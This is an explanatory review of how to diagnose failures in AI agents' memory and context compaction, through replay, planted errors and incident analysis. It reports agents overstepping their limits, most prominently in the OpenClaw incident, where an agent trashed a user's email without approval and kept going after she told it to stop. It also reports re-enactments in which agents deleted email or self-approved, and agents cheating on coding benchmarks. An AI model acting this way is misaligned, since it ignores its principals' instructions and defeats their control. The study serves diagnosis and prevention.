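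| Same content, different source | Put the allergy in the user's message instead of a record | Does the model treat the fact differently because it comes from memory? |
| Neutral text of equal length | Replace the other retrieved records with harmless text | Did their content cause the problem, or just the amount of text? |

Changing a claim's stated source can greatly affect how often a model corrects it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), which took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The model explicitly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when they appeared as its own reasoning.

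In *The Memory Curse* (2026), agents with a long record of past rounds stopped cooperating in a repeated game. Replacing most of that record with invented cooperative rounds raised one model's cooperation from 6.9% to 97.4%. The history stayed the same length, so length alone can't explain the breakdown.

### Repair and removal can give different answers

Removing a suspect record is a quick test, but it can make the record look unimportant. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents on 150 tasks, giving the agent a correct version of one record, a corrupted version or no record, and keeping everything else the same. In one example, the agent's memory lists a code branch as unprotected, although the team's rules now protect it, so the agent proposes a forced update that the rules forbid.

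| Record | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0.0% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |

Removing the corrupted record prevented most of the unsafe actions but raised the success rate by only 6.6 points. Correcting it raised success by 42 points, because the agent needed the information to finish the task. An investigator who looked only at the success rate after removal might conclude that the record hardly mattered.

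Removing a record can also mislead when two records contain the same error. Taking out one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the false information, so the investigator has to edit both.

StateWise uses the same kind of edit before the agent acts. It removes or changes one record, asks the model to plan again, and checks whether the proposed action has changed. This takes less work than running the task to the end, but it only shows that the plan depends on the record, which may still be accurate. StateWise therefore checks the record against the current environment, or asks the developer, before correcting it.

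With this method, agents that started from a corrupted record succeeded in 93.3% of tasks, compared with the 80.7% they achieved with a correct record. Some of the gain must therefore come from the extra checks and information rather than from the repair itself. The corrections also lasted in a separate test of four consecutive tasks, where agents completed 92.7% of the later tasks after StateWise had intervened during the first, compared with 1.0% when the record stayed corrupted.

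### Planting errors on purpose

Repairing a real failure shows what would have prevented it, while planting an error in a healthy memory shows how much damage that kind of error does. Jiang and colleagues planted errors for questions that their system, running on a 30-billion-parameter model, had answered correctly. For faults in writing, a model rewrote the relevant records to omit the needed fact or give a plausible false value. The researchers checked that the edited records no longer supported the right answer, carried them through every later merge, and asked the question again.

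Any edit can change later model calls, even if it preserves every fact. Each planted error in a record therefore had a control, usually the same record with its sentences in reverse order.

| Planted error | Cases | Wrong after the error | Wrong after the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact omitted from the record | 130 | 28% | 3% |
| False value in the record | 133 | 45% | 2% |
| Image and its description removed | 12 | 50% | 0% |
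| Image described as something else | 12 | 33% | 0% |
| Fact lost in a merge | 11 | 45% | 0% |
| Record ranked too low to reach the prompt | 289 | 45% | no control |
| Two similar records added to the prompt | 320 | 8% | 8% |

The control in the last row added the two records least similar to the question. It caused just as many wrong answers, so the similar records did no measurable extra harm. Without this control, the 8% would have looked like the effect of misleading records.

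The damage depended mostly on whether the memory held the fact elsewhere. When nothing else supported the correct answer, false values led to wrong answers in 71% of cases, compared with 3% for the controls. When other records or images still supported it, the figures were 12% and 2%. A record can therefore be badly wrong without affecting the answer under investigation.

For each of the 267 answers that had become wrong after a planted error, Jiang and colleagues then restored only the damaged fact in the final memory and asked the question again. Of these answers, 209 became correct again, 55 were chance changes or also went wrong under the control, and 3 stayed wrong. So in about a fifth of the cases, the planted error did not cause the wrong answer.

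Planted errors are also useful for testing diagnostic methods, because the researchers know where each fault began. MemDoctor scored 67% on these planted errors at locating the source stage when it had the information that its answer was wrong. The error rates don't show how often such faults occur naturally, because the researchers chose the faults and kept only edits that passed their checks.

### Errors that the user carries forward

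A wrong answer can also remain outside the memory. If the agent suggests satay and the user then asks for a shopping list, the user is already asking for satay ingredients. Repairing record 17 at that point leaves the mistake in the conversation.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, separated these two routes. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns and inserted a correct or false statement by the assistant at the third turn. They separately controlled which version went into memory and which one the simulated user responded to. This gave four continuations, with the error in neither place, in memory only, in the user's next question only, or in both.

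With Qwen2.5-7B, introducing the error by both routes raised the share of ordinary replies containing it by 58 percentage points one turn later. After twelve turns, the difference had fallen to 4 points. But when the model was asked about the false fact one turn after the error, it repeated the error 94 points more often than in the clean conversations. Ordinary replies can therefore look correct while the memory still contains the error.

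In a further test, the researchers made one repair three turns after the error and then kept asking about the fact.

| Repair | Remaining excess of wrong answers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points | |
| Conversation only | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

Most of the error came through memory, but repairing memory alone left almost a third of the effect. The comparison somewhat favours the memory route, because the researchers kept only conversations in which the false statement had definitely entered memory. They used a simulated user and small models, so the proportions may differ in real conversations.

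### Separating what the agent saw from what it did

A faulty record can also cause damage that remains after the record is corrected. Suppose the agent ordered peanut sauce in session 15 because record 17 no longer mentioned the allergy. If the investigator restores session 20 and repairs only the record, the agent sees the allergy alongside a recent order for peanut sauce. That combination would never have arisen if the record had been correct all along.

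This replay measures the effect of what the agent saw in session 20, given everything it had already done. To measure the full effect of the lost allergy, the investigator has to start the replay before the order or correct the order history as well. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on a series of bugs, to show how much earlier actions can matter. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one with correct code, but 36.5% when they built on their own earlier work.

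Other records may have copied the error. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* tested a method that traces these copies, disables records with no other support and reruns only the affected steps. It corrected 85.3% of the failed answers, compared with 77.3% for a method in which a language model judged what to repair. But when the researchers reused the repaired memory, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the language-model method. A correct answer on replay therefore doesn't prove that the error is gone from memory.

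Replay can't undo a sent email or a payment, so a tool that changes the outside world needs either a simulated version that the investigator can reset or a specific way to reverse its action.

### When several steps share the blame

Sometimes the investigator suspects a step but doesn't know what the correct output would have been. For such cases, *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) keeps the earlier steps as they were, asks the same model to redo the suspected step, and lets the run continue many times. If the failure becomes less common, the outcome was sensitive to that step or to something after it.

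Redoing an early step also redoes every later step, so a harmless early step can appear to have caused the failure. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose effect has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last point where a new decision could still have prevented the failure.

The rule can miss faults that recur on every attempt. If the merge prompt tells the model to keep only one preference per record, every new attempt may drop the allergy. Redoing the merge would then not fix the result, even though the prompt is at fault. The investigator has to supply a correct merge instead, which Shah's method also allows.

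Two steps can also cause a failure only in combination. Shah's test used an artificial run in which both had to go wrong, and its figures imply that each did so 30% of the time when redone. The chance of failure is then:

- 1 if both steps stay as they were
- 0.3 if one is redone and the other stays as it was
- 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if both are redone

Redoing either step alone lowers the chance of failure by 0.7. Redoing both lowers it by 0.91, which is less than the sum of the two separate effects, 1.4. The Shapley value, which also divides shared errors between memory stages, averages each step's effect over the two possible orders. A step contributes 0.7 if it is redone first and 0.91 − 0.7 = 0.21 if it is redone second, for an average of 0.455. Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about zero for a third step that didn't matter.

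These artificial runs are the only validation, so it remains unclear how well the method works on real agents. With only two suspected faults, the investigator can use a simpler test. For the satay menu, this means running four versions, with the record repaired, the search repaired, both repaired or neither. If only the version with both repairs avoids peanuts, either fault alone would have been enough to cause the failure.

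### Checking that the replay is faithful

Testing a cause by replay assumes that the restored agent is in the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure and report a *replay certificate*, the rate at which unedited restored runs agree with a reference run.

They tested their own snapshots at 24 points in a simulated environment where tools fail at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model could add variation. At each point they restored five copies. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but differed from the live run in 9 cases when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 cases when 20% failed.

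The snapshots had saved the environment but not the position in the stream of random numbers that decided which calls would fail. Every copy restarted from the same wrong position, so the copies matched each other but not the original run. When the researchers saved and restored that position too, all 24 cases matched the live run at both failure rates. Comparing the copies only with each other would have missed the problem. Comparing final results would also have missed it, because the script retried each failed call until it succeeded and always got the same grade. The experiment doesn't show whether such differences would change the behaviour of an agent run by a language model.

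*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) found that measured fidelity also depends on what is compared. Liu and Lu reran the recorded code of 71 failed tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps. With the original settings, 42 runs reproduced the printed output, the database changes and the test result. When they reset the random number generator before each interaction, 68 runs did.

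Most of the 26 extra cases differed only in the text of login tokens. Apart from printed text, 66 runs matched with the original settings and 70 with the resets. The four additional cases had real differences in their databases, although their test results were the same.

Restored copies can pass every check and still have hidden differences that matter later. In one case, two copies matched on all three checks, but one had used the same login token throughout and the other had used many. When the researchers logged out with the current token, an older token stopped working in one copy and continued to work in the other. In an agent's memory, hidden state could include the search index, a queue of unfinished merges or the date that an expiry rule uses.

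### When the model can't repeat a run exactly

A model on a provider's servers usually can't be replayed exactly. Even with the temperature set to zero, different hardware or a different mix of simultaneous requests can introduce small numerical changes that alter the output (*AgentReplay*, 2026). A fixed random seed doesn't guarantee the same output either (*Replayable Financial Agents*, 2026). In a small test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, a hosted model reproduced none of four responses to identical requests with the same seed, while a setup they controlled reproduced all 34.

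Exact replay needs the same model weights, software, data and settings, so *NovaFabric* (2026) recommends it for open-weight models and systems on an organisation's own computers. Testing an open-weight model in place of a hosted one gives a result for the open-weight model, which may not hold for the hosted one.

The practical alternative is to compare failure rates. The investigator starts the edited and unedited runs from the same restored state and alternates between them, so that any change on the provider's side affects both. The unedited runs should fail about as often as the original system did. Otherwise, the restored state may be missing something important.

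Detecting a small effect takes many runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp estimate that a study with 288 starting points and three runs per condition could detect a difference of about 8 to 10 percentage points. With 36 to 48 starting points, it could detect only differences of around 20 points or more. They haven't run this study, but their estimates show why replaying one failed menu can reveal a large effect but not a small one.

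The tools need to behave consistently too. Saved responses work only while the agent makes the same calls. With the allergy back in memory, the agent might search for different recipes, which the saved responses won't cover. A simulated tool can answer new calls if the investigator resets it before every run.

If a closed memory service doesn't let the investigator restore its store, they can still edit the record in the saved prompt and call the model again. This tests whether the model would have used the allergy if it had received it, but not whether the service's search would have found it. If the provider has retired the model that wrote the menu, a replay can show only what the replacement model would do.

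## When compression loses an instruction

A long-running agent also has to compress the record of its current task. When messages and tool results come close to filling the model's context window, the harness replaces the earlier ones with a summary. Developers call this compaction. The agent can often look up a fact that the summary left out, but it usually can't do the same for an instruction such as "ask me first", and it may not know that one existed.

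In February 2026, an agent began clearing out a user's inbox although she had told it to wait for her approval. She blamed compaction, and researchers have since based an experiment on the case. Her explanation is plausible, but the published evidence doesn't prove it.

### The OpenClaw incident

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini, where it had access to her email. On February 23 she posted that it was deleting her inbox and that she couldn't stop it from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes a screenshot of the chat. By her account, she had asked the agent to check "this inbox too" and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to".

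The screenshot shows the agent sending a series of commands. One comment reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old", and another command is meant to trash everything from before February 15 that isn't on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what the agent was doing. The commands continued as she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", a minute apart. She finally killed the processes on the Mac.

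| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent issued commands to trash email in bulk | The screenshot |
| It continued after Yue told it to stop | The screenshot |
| Yue had told it to wait for approval | Yue's quotation of her own message, which the agent later confirmed |
| It trashed or archived hundreds of emails | The agent's later message |
| Compaction removed the instruction | Yue's explanation |

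Accounts differ on how much email the agent deleted, if any. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says the agent "attempted to delete" emails, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* says the agent deleted hundreds. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher telling a conference that "it deleted her entire inbox". None gives a count taken from the mailbox.

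The reports also differ on the cause. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* states as fact that the summary omitted the rule. The AI Incident Database attributes that explanation to Yue, and the OECD entry doesn't mention compaction. None of these reports reproduces the summary. Yue could have read it on her own machine, but she doesn't say in her posts whether she did.

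### Other explanations

Yue's explanation fits what she reported. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and it failed on an inbox large enough to trigger compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that the rule was given only in the chat, whereas text in the agent's MEMORY.md file survives compaction. But a larger inbox also means more steps and more text between the rule and the current action, so the model might have stopped following the rule even if it was still in context.

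Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without her approval. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." If that answer were accurate, the failure would be a fault of use, because the model would have had the rule and broken it.

The agent's answer is weak evidence because Yue's question contained the rule, so a model that had lost it could still agree with her and apologise. She also asked after killing the processes, and by then the agent may have had a different context, perhaps one that included the original message again. The prompt behind the first deletion, unlike this later conversation, would show what was in the model's context at the time.

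OpenClaw reads standing instructions from text files. When someone suggested that these instructions had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones like that she could find. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her next remark: "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet." A leftover instruction to be proactive could have outweighed the rule, or guided the agent after compaction removed the rule.

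According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts when Yue asked it to check this inbox "too". The summary might have merged the two jobs, or the model might have confused them without any compaction.

Even if compaction started the deletions, a second fault probably kept them going, because losing the first instruction can't by itself explain why the agent kept deleting after Yue told it to stop. The harness may have held her messages until the current run finished, or the model may have received them and carried on. Commenters told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded "stop" command, but none of her messages in the screenshot consisted of that word alone.

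### What would settle the matter

Five kinds of record would answer most of these questions:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Each summary, with the context it replaced | Whether the rule went in and whether it came out |
| The times of each compaction and of the first deletion | Whether compaction came first |
| The full prompt for the first deletion | Whether the model had the rule from any source, and whether it also had an instruction to be proactive |
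| The prompts that followed Yue's stop messages | Whether the model ever received them |
| The results of the commands, and the mailbox's own log | How many emails the agent moved, and when |

The timing of a fault can be enough to rule out compaction as its cause. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined coding agents whose tasks came with three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, but the agents had already started to cheat before that compaction, so the loss can't explain why they started.

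If the times don't rule it out, a replay could test whether the loss mattered. The investigator would restore a test copy of the mailbox to its state at the last compaction before the first deletion, then let the agent continue several times from each of three contexts: the summary as it was, the same summary with Yue's rule put back, and the original context. The usual controls for chance and for a faithful restore would apply. The original context should still fit for a while, since harnesses normally compact before the window is full.

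| Summary as it was | Rule put back | Original context | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes | Waits | Waits | Compaction lost the rule |
| Deletes | Deletes | Waits | Compaction lost or changed something else as well |
| Deletes | Deletes | Deletes | The model disregards the rule, or another instruction overrides it |
| Waits | Waits | Waits | The deletion was a rare event, or the restored state differs from the original |

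If the agent deletes email in every condition, the investigator can repeat the test without any remaining "be proactive" instruction.

### A re-enactment

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on an imitation of Yue's inbox. They gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest which ones to delete, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens, using a prompt they describe as consistent with the incident. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion.

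The researchers made 20 compacted runs and continued each one with five different phrasings, such as "Keep going", for a total of 100 continuations. They then repeated the continuations from the same summaries and mailboxes, but restated the rule in the first message.

| Stage | Continuations with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
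| After compaction, with the rule restated | 13 of 100 |

The first row contains only 20 separate runs, each counted five times, so the true rate before compaction could be as high as about 14%. The agent was also earlier in the task in those runs. The other two rows make a fairer comparison because they differ only in whether the rule was restated. Restating it prevented more than half of the violations.

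The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 continuations. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had lost the rule (37%). Losing the rule therefore made a violation more likely, but the agent still deleted no email in most of the continuations without it.

The 13 violations that occurred with the rule restated are faults of use. In one case, the agent wrote its own approval-like statement and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

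These results make compaction the leading explanation for the start of Yue's incident, since 28 of the 30 continuations with deletions had lost the rule. The experiment can't confirm this, because it had no second archiving job or leftover instructions, and Yue's setup may have used a different model.

### Compaction with and without the rule

When compaction removes a rule, it also shortens the context and rewrites the rest of it, and either change might make an agent careless. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separated these effects in simulated workplace tasks. In one task, the agent must prepare the rollback of a failed software release but leave the rollback itself to the release owner. After the safe check fails, the agent gains access to a tool that would carry out the rollback, but it can still ask the owner, as it could from the start.

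The researchers tested five models on four such tasks, with 100 runs for each kind of context:

| Context | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| Full original context | 0% |
| Summary that kept the constraints | 0% |
| Summary that omitted the constraints | 87% |

A program judged each run by what had changed in the simulated system, so the results don't depend on the agent's own account. A summary that kept the constraints was as safe as the full context, so the loss of the constraints must explain nearly all of the difference in safety.

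The 87% does not measure how often compaction causes violations in practice, because the researchers decided what the summaries would omit. They also chose four tasks that had produced many violations before. Across ten tasks, agents without the constraints took an unauthorised action in 62% of runs, with rates ranging from 20% for granting access rights to 100% for the rollback. The rate also varied by model, from 30% to 92%. Some models asked for approval even when nothing in the summary required it.

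In an earlier experiment on six other tasks, even agents with the full constraints broke them in 9.3% of the runs where a forbidden action was available. When none was available, the violation rate was zero with or without the constraints. An instruction can therefore be missing for a long time before anyone notices. In the cases that Ying and colleagues describe, the agents' status messages still sounded confident and showed no sign of the loss.

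### How often summaries drop instructions

Estimates of how many instructions survive compaction vary widely. Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long conversations, and the compaction methods they tested kept 17% of them on average. GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user constraints and found that compaction kept about 81%.

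The second figure is probably closer to ordinary coding work, because a real user's constraints usually concern the work in progress, whereas an instruction inserted into an unrelated conversation has little connection with the text around it. But 81% is an average. Instructions about how to work and what not to do disappeared about six times as often as descriptions of what to build, and that difference matters for Yue's case.

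A harness can keep such instructions separate from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting instruction to a list and append the list after every summary. This kept more than 90% of the instructions, and a model that received the list chose the compliant action in 93% to 96% of test questions. After the incident, OpenClaw similarly wrote Yue's rule into its memory. An investigator can also see at once from the list whether a rule was in force.

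### Testing one compaction at a time

A long run may go through several compactions, and its final result doesn't show which of them did harm. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of each compaction separately. They adapted OpenClaw's compaction procedure and ran it in AppWorld, the set of simulated phone and web apps.

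At each of 590 compaction points, they restored the same app state and let the agent continue for up to five actions from each of two contexts. One still contained the recent messages and tool results in full. In the other, a new summary had replaced all but the last turn. They ran three or five continuations from each context, 4,640 in total.

At the first action, continuations from the new summary averaged 0.108 more failed actions, about one extra failure in every nine continuations. Repeated lookups increased by only 0.031 at that point, but rose at the second action and stayed above the control. The agents seem to have lost track of what they had established, run into an error and then looked the information up again.

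They could do that because AppWorld keeps its data, so an agent that has forgotten a playlist or a contact can request it again. This also explains why deleting the oldest messages without summarising them, a much cruder method, worked as well as summaries at most context limits. Summaries did clearly better only at the tightest limit, where agents completed 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with deletion. Yue's agent could likewise have listed her inbox again, but the inbox didn't contain her instruction. To recover it, the agent would have had to read a saved transcript or ask her.

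### Where the harm is concentrated

Five actions are too few to show whether the agent eventually finishes the task. In a follow-up, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, let the continuations run to the end and switched off all later compaction. They examined 197 compaction points from 82 runs, with nine continuations from each context, and calculated two effects:

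- harm = success rate from the original context − success rate from the summary
- extra work = average steps from the summary − average steps from the original context

Of the 197 compactions, 151 lengthened the rest of the run, but only 12 did so by more than five steps. Compaction lowered the success rate in 47 cases, 11 of them by more than 0.5. With nine continuations on each side, a difference of one or two successes could easily be chance, so the 11 large drops are better evidence of harm than the full set of 47.

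Whether a run succeeded did not reliably show whether its compactions had done damage. In the 15 failed runs, 43 of the 67 compactions made no difference to the success rate. In the 67 successful runs, 27 compactions lowered the success rate. Someone who blamed every summary in a failed run would mostly blame harmless ones and miss the harmful ones in successful runs.

Min and colleagues also prove that the separate harms account for the whole loss:

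success rate with compaction = success rate without it − average total harm per run

This holds because each harm compares the summary with a continuation that the harness never compacts again, so no loss counts twice. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its tasks without compaction, and each run has three compactions with average harms of 0, 2 and 6 percentage points. With compaction, it will complete 82%. Repairing the third summary would recover most of the loss.

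### Tasks lost after one compaction

The harm is greater when a summary has to be very short. In *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), twelve models each compacted the history of 200 web search, coding and office tasks to about a tenth of its length. A fixed agent that had already solved every task in three out of three attempts then resumed from a point 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through a successful run, with the summary in place of the history.

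| Model that wrote the summary | Tasks lost |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 40.5% |
| Average of all twelve | 43.3% |

Some of these losses may come from the test's action limit. The agent could take only as many further actions as the original run had needed, so a few repeated lookups could use them up. When the harness compacted search tasks at the 75% point, 96% of the failed runs had run out of actions. A few tasks might also have failed on a fourth attempt without any compaction.

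As in AppWorld, the damage depended on what the agent could find again. At later resumption points, success on coding tasks rose from 64.0% to 86.1% because the agent's edits were already saved in the code, while success on search tasks fell from 52.9% to 34.6% because the evidence existed only in the history. The harness always passed on the original task instructions word for word, so these losses involve evidence and progress, not forgotten user instructions like Yue's.

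### Keeping the fact but changing its status

A summary can also mislead while containing every relevant fact. In one search task, the agent had to find an article with seven authors. Before compaction, it found a promising article, saw that it had eight authors and moved on. All twelve summaries mentioned the eight authors. Three recorded the article as ruled out and one noted the mismatch, and the agent solved the task from all four. The other eight described the article as still a possible answer. The agent succeeded three times from these, after 22 to 36 actions, and ran out of actions five times while checking the same article again.

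Another task asked for the girls' school that had merged with a boys' school to form a new one with a Latin name. Just after the agent came across Emmanuel College, which fits the merger but has a Hebrew name, a summary listed it under the heading "Answer Identified". The agent submitted the wrong school two actions later, with 29 left. The summaries also described the town as a gold-rush town, a detail that was not in the question and that the agent had guessed from its early searches.

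| Status before compaction | Status in the summary | What the agent did next |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | Still possible | Checked it again |
| Possible, with a known conflict | The answer | Submitted it |
| The agent's own guess | Part of the question | Searched in the wrong places |
| Suggested for deletion, awaiting approval | To be deleted | Deleted it |

The last row comes from the re-enactment of Yue's inbox. In one session that Wang and colleagues describe, the summary replaced the request for suggestions with a task to delete promotional email and spam, and the agent then deleted ten messages.

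To see how common such changes are, Chen and colleagues had a model list what each task still required and compare the list with the summaries. The summaries preserved 69.1% of the items, omitted 25.3% and distorted 5.6%. In runs that ended early with a wrong result, 56.7% of the summaries presented an open question as settled, compared with 46.0% in runs that ran out of actions. The researchers report these rates only for failed runs, so the rates don't measure how often the agent recovers from the same mistake.

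A search of the summary for key words would miss all four changes in the table. An investigator also has to compare each item's status in the summary with its status in the original context, such as whether it was confirmed or tentative, finished or pending, approved or only suggested. In the inbox case, the needed fact is that Yue hadn't yet approved anything, so a summary that lists the right emails but omits that fact has a compress fault.

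## Using the diagnosis in incident reports and in assigning responsibility

Suppose the agent that suggested satay belongs to a meal-delivery firm and can place orders. It orders the dish, and the user ends up in hospital after eating it. An investigator traces the fault to the merge in session 9, which dropped the peanut allergy from record 17. The engineers now know what to repair, but the user, the insurers and perhaps a court still need to know who is responsible. More than one company may have affected that merge and what followed it.

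### Who controls each stage

Up to five parties can affect what an agent remembers. A model developer trains the base model. A memory vendor may write the prompts that extract and merge records, and may also run the search. The firm that assembles and deploys the agent picks the model and the vendor, changes their settings and decides which actions need approval. The user states facts and can ask for deletions. An outsider can write an email or a web page whose text the agent stores.

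| Fault | Who may be able to prevent it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Write: the fact never became a record | The vendor, or the firm if it added instructions or runs its own memory | The full input and output of the extraction call, and who wrote each part of its prompt |
| Write: an outsider's text became a false record | The outsider, and the vendor or firm that let outside text into memory | Provenance back to the email or page, and the rule that admitted it |
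| Compress: a merge or summary dropped the fact | The vendor or firm that designed the merge | The versions before and after, the merge prompt and the model version |
| Store: the record disappeared | Whoever set the expiry rule or ran the migration, or the user who asked for the deletion | The deletion entry, with the rule or person behind it |
| Retrieve: the search missed an intact record | The vendor for the ranking, the firm for the query and the number of results | The record's rank, the cutoff and who set it |
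| Use: the model misused intact evidence | The model developer, or the firm that chose the model and wrote its instructions | The saved prompt, and reruns of it with this model and others |
| Outside the memory: a wrong answer led straight to a harmful action | The firm that gave the agent its permissions | The approval settings and the tool log |

A missed record's rank in the search results can show who could have prevented the failure. Suppose the allergy record was intact but ranked seventh, and the firm had asked for five results. The firm could have asked for ten, or the vendor could have built a better ranking. If the record ranked 400th, no reasonable number of results would have included it, so only the vendor could have fixed the search.

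The model's part is harder to separate, because an extraction call may combine a vendor's prompt, a firm's extra instructions and a developer's model. If a rerun with a different model keeps the fact, whoever chose the model could also have prevented the loss.

### Four questions about responsibility

People use "responsible" for at least four different things:

1. **What caused the failure?** Traces and replays can answer this.
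2. **Who could have prevented it?** This depends on who controlled the faulty stage or a later safeguard, and on what they could have known at the time.
3. **Who had a duty to prevent it?** The answer comes from contracts, documentation, professional standards and law.
4. **Who is legally liable?** A court decides this under rules about damage and proof, and may hold a company liable even if nobody was careless.

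A stage diagnosis helps with cause and prevention. It can't establish a duty or a liability.

### Two faults behind one order

In the satay case, suppose that a vendor runs the memory and designed the merge. Suppose also that the firm lets the agent order food without showing the user each dish's allergens and asking for confirmation. The investigator replays the order 20 times in each of four versions, with a simulated user who refuses any dish marked as containing peanuts. The results are invented:

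| Version | Orders with peanuts |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 18 of 20 |
| Allergy restored to record 17 | 1 of 20 |
| Allergen check added | 0 of 20 |
| Both | 0 of 20 |

Either repair would almost always have prevented the order, so the harm depended on both faults. The source stage is compress, and a report that named only that stage would implicate only the vendor. The missing check isn't part of the memory, so no search through the records would find it.

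The merge isn't the more serious fault just because it came first. The firm had the last chance to prevent the harm, and an allergen check would also have caught an allergy that was never written to memory or never retrieved.

The duties depend on facts that no trace contains. Suppose the vendor's documentation warns that merges can drop details, and offers a protected field for safety information that merges never change. If the firm left that field empty, much of the responsibility shifts to the firm. If the vendor had instead promised that merges always keep health information, the vendor would bear much more of it, even though the logs would be the same.

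Dividing responsibility using the replay results would make each company's share depend on which repairs the investigator thought to test. The Shapley value assigns 0.425 to the merge and 0.475 to the check. If an allergy warning on the customer's account would also have prevented every peanut order, including it in the calculation would cut each of these shares to about 0.3, even though neither company had done anything different.

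### What to keep and what to report

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors include training and the harness, contextual factors include the task and the information the agent receives, and cognitive errors are mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting.

A memory fault can fit more than one group of factors. The merge in session 9 was a fault in the harness, which makes it a system factor. By session 20 its result looks like outdated information, which is a contextual factor. An investigator who examined only the last session could easily classify the fault as contextual and miss the merge.

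Ezell and colleagues also recommend that incident reports include the exact model and system versions, non-sensitive settings, basic information about the tools and a redacted log. They say developers and deployers should keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, and share them with investigators on request.

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to list what to document when someone attacks an agent. Unlike Ezell and colleagues, they explicitly include everything the agent read from memory and every change it wrote. If the agent can write to its memory, they want its contents recorded in full. They also ask for the chain of delegation, meaning which person or agent started an action and on whose behalf. They wrote the list for security incidents but suggest that its description of the agent could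 serve for other incidents too.

Here is how the two lists would serve an investigator looking for a memory fault:

| Evidence | Ezell and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt behind the failure | Yes | Yes |
| The calls that wrote and merged records | Yes, if the company logs the memory manager as a component | Yes |
| Earlier versions of each record | Not listed | Yes, through the recorded changes |
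| The source of each record | Not listed for memory | Yes |
| Deletions and expiry | Not listed | Yes, if the company logs them as changes |
| Records the search passed over, with their ranks | No | No |
| The exact model version | Yes | Not listed separately |

Together, the lists would be enough to find the merge in session 9. They would also cover the summary and prompts that remain unpublished in the OpenClaw inbox incident. If a search failed, an investigator could see that the record existed and that the search didn't return it. Without the ranks, though, they couldn't tell whether the vendor's ranking or the firm's cutoff caused the failure.

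Neither list requires the results of a rerun or a test with gold evidence. A company could supply every listed item and still blame a merge for a failure that happened by chance. But Ezell and colleagues ask for the settings and access that investigators need to reconstruct an incident, so someone else could run those tests.

How long companies keep logs matters as much as what the logs contain. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation begins, and they give Anthropic's 30 days as an example of current practice. The user mentioned the allergy in March, the merge happened in April and the order came in September. With a 30-day limit, the logs of both the conversation and the merge would have been gone for months. It would be better to keep a memory record's versions and source messages for as long as the agent can use the record.

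### The EU's rules on logs and incidents

The EU's AI Act has rules on logging and reporting serious incidents for high-risk AI systems. These include certain systems used in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and access to essential services (Annex III), as well as AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one (Annex I). The rules would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that orders meals, even if a mistaken order puts someone in hospital.

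| Rules | Who or what they cover | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logging | High-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for Annex III, 2 August 2028 for Annex I |
| AI Act, serious incidents | Providers of high-risk systems | Formally 2 August 2026, in practice with the high-risk rules |
| AI Act, serious incidents involving general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
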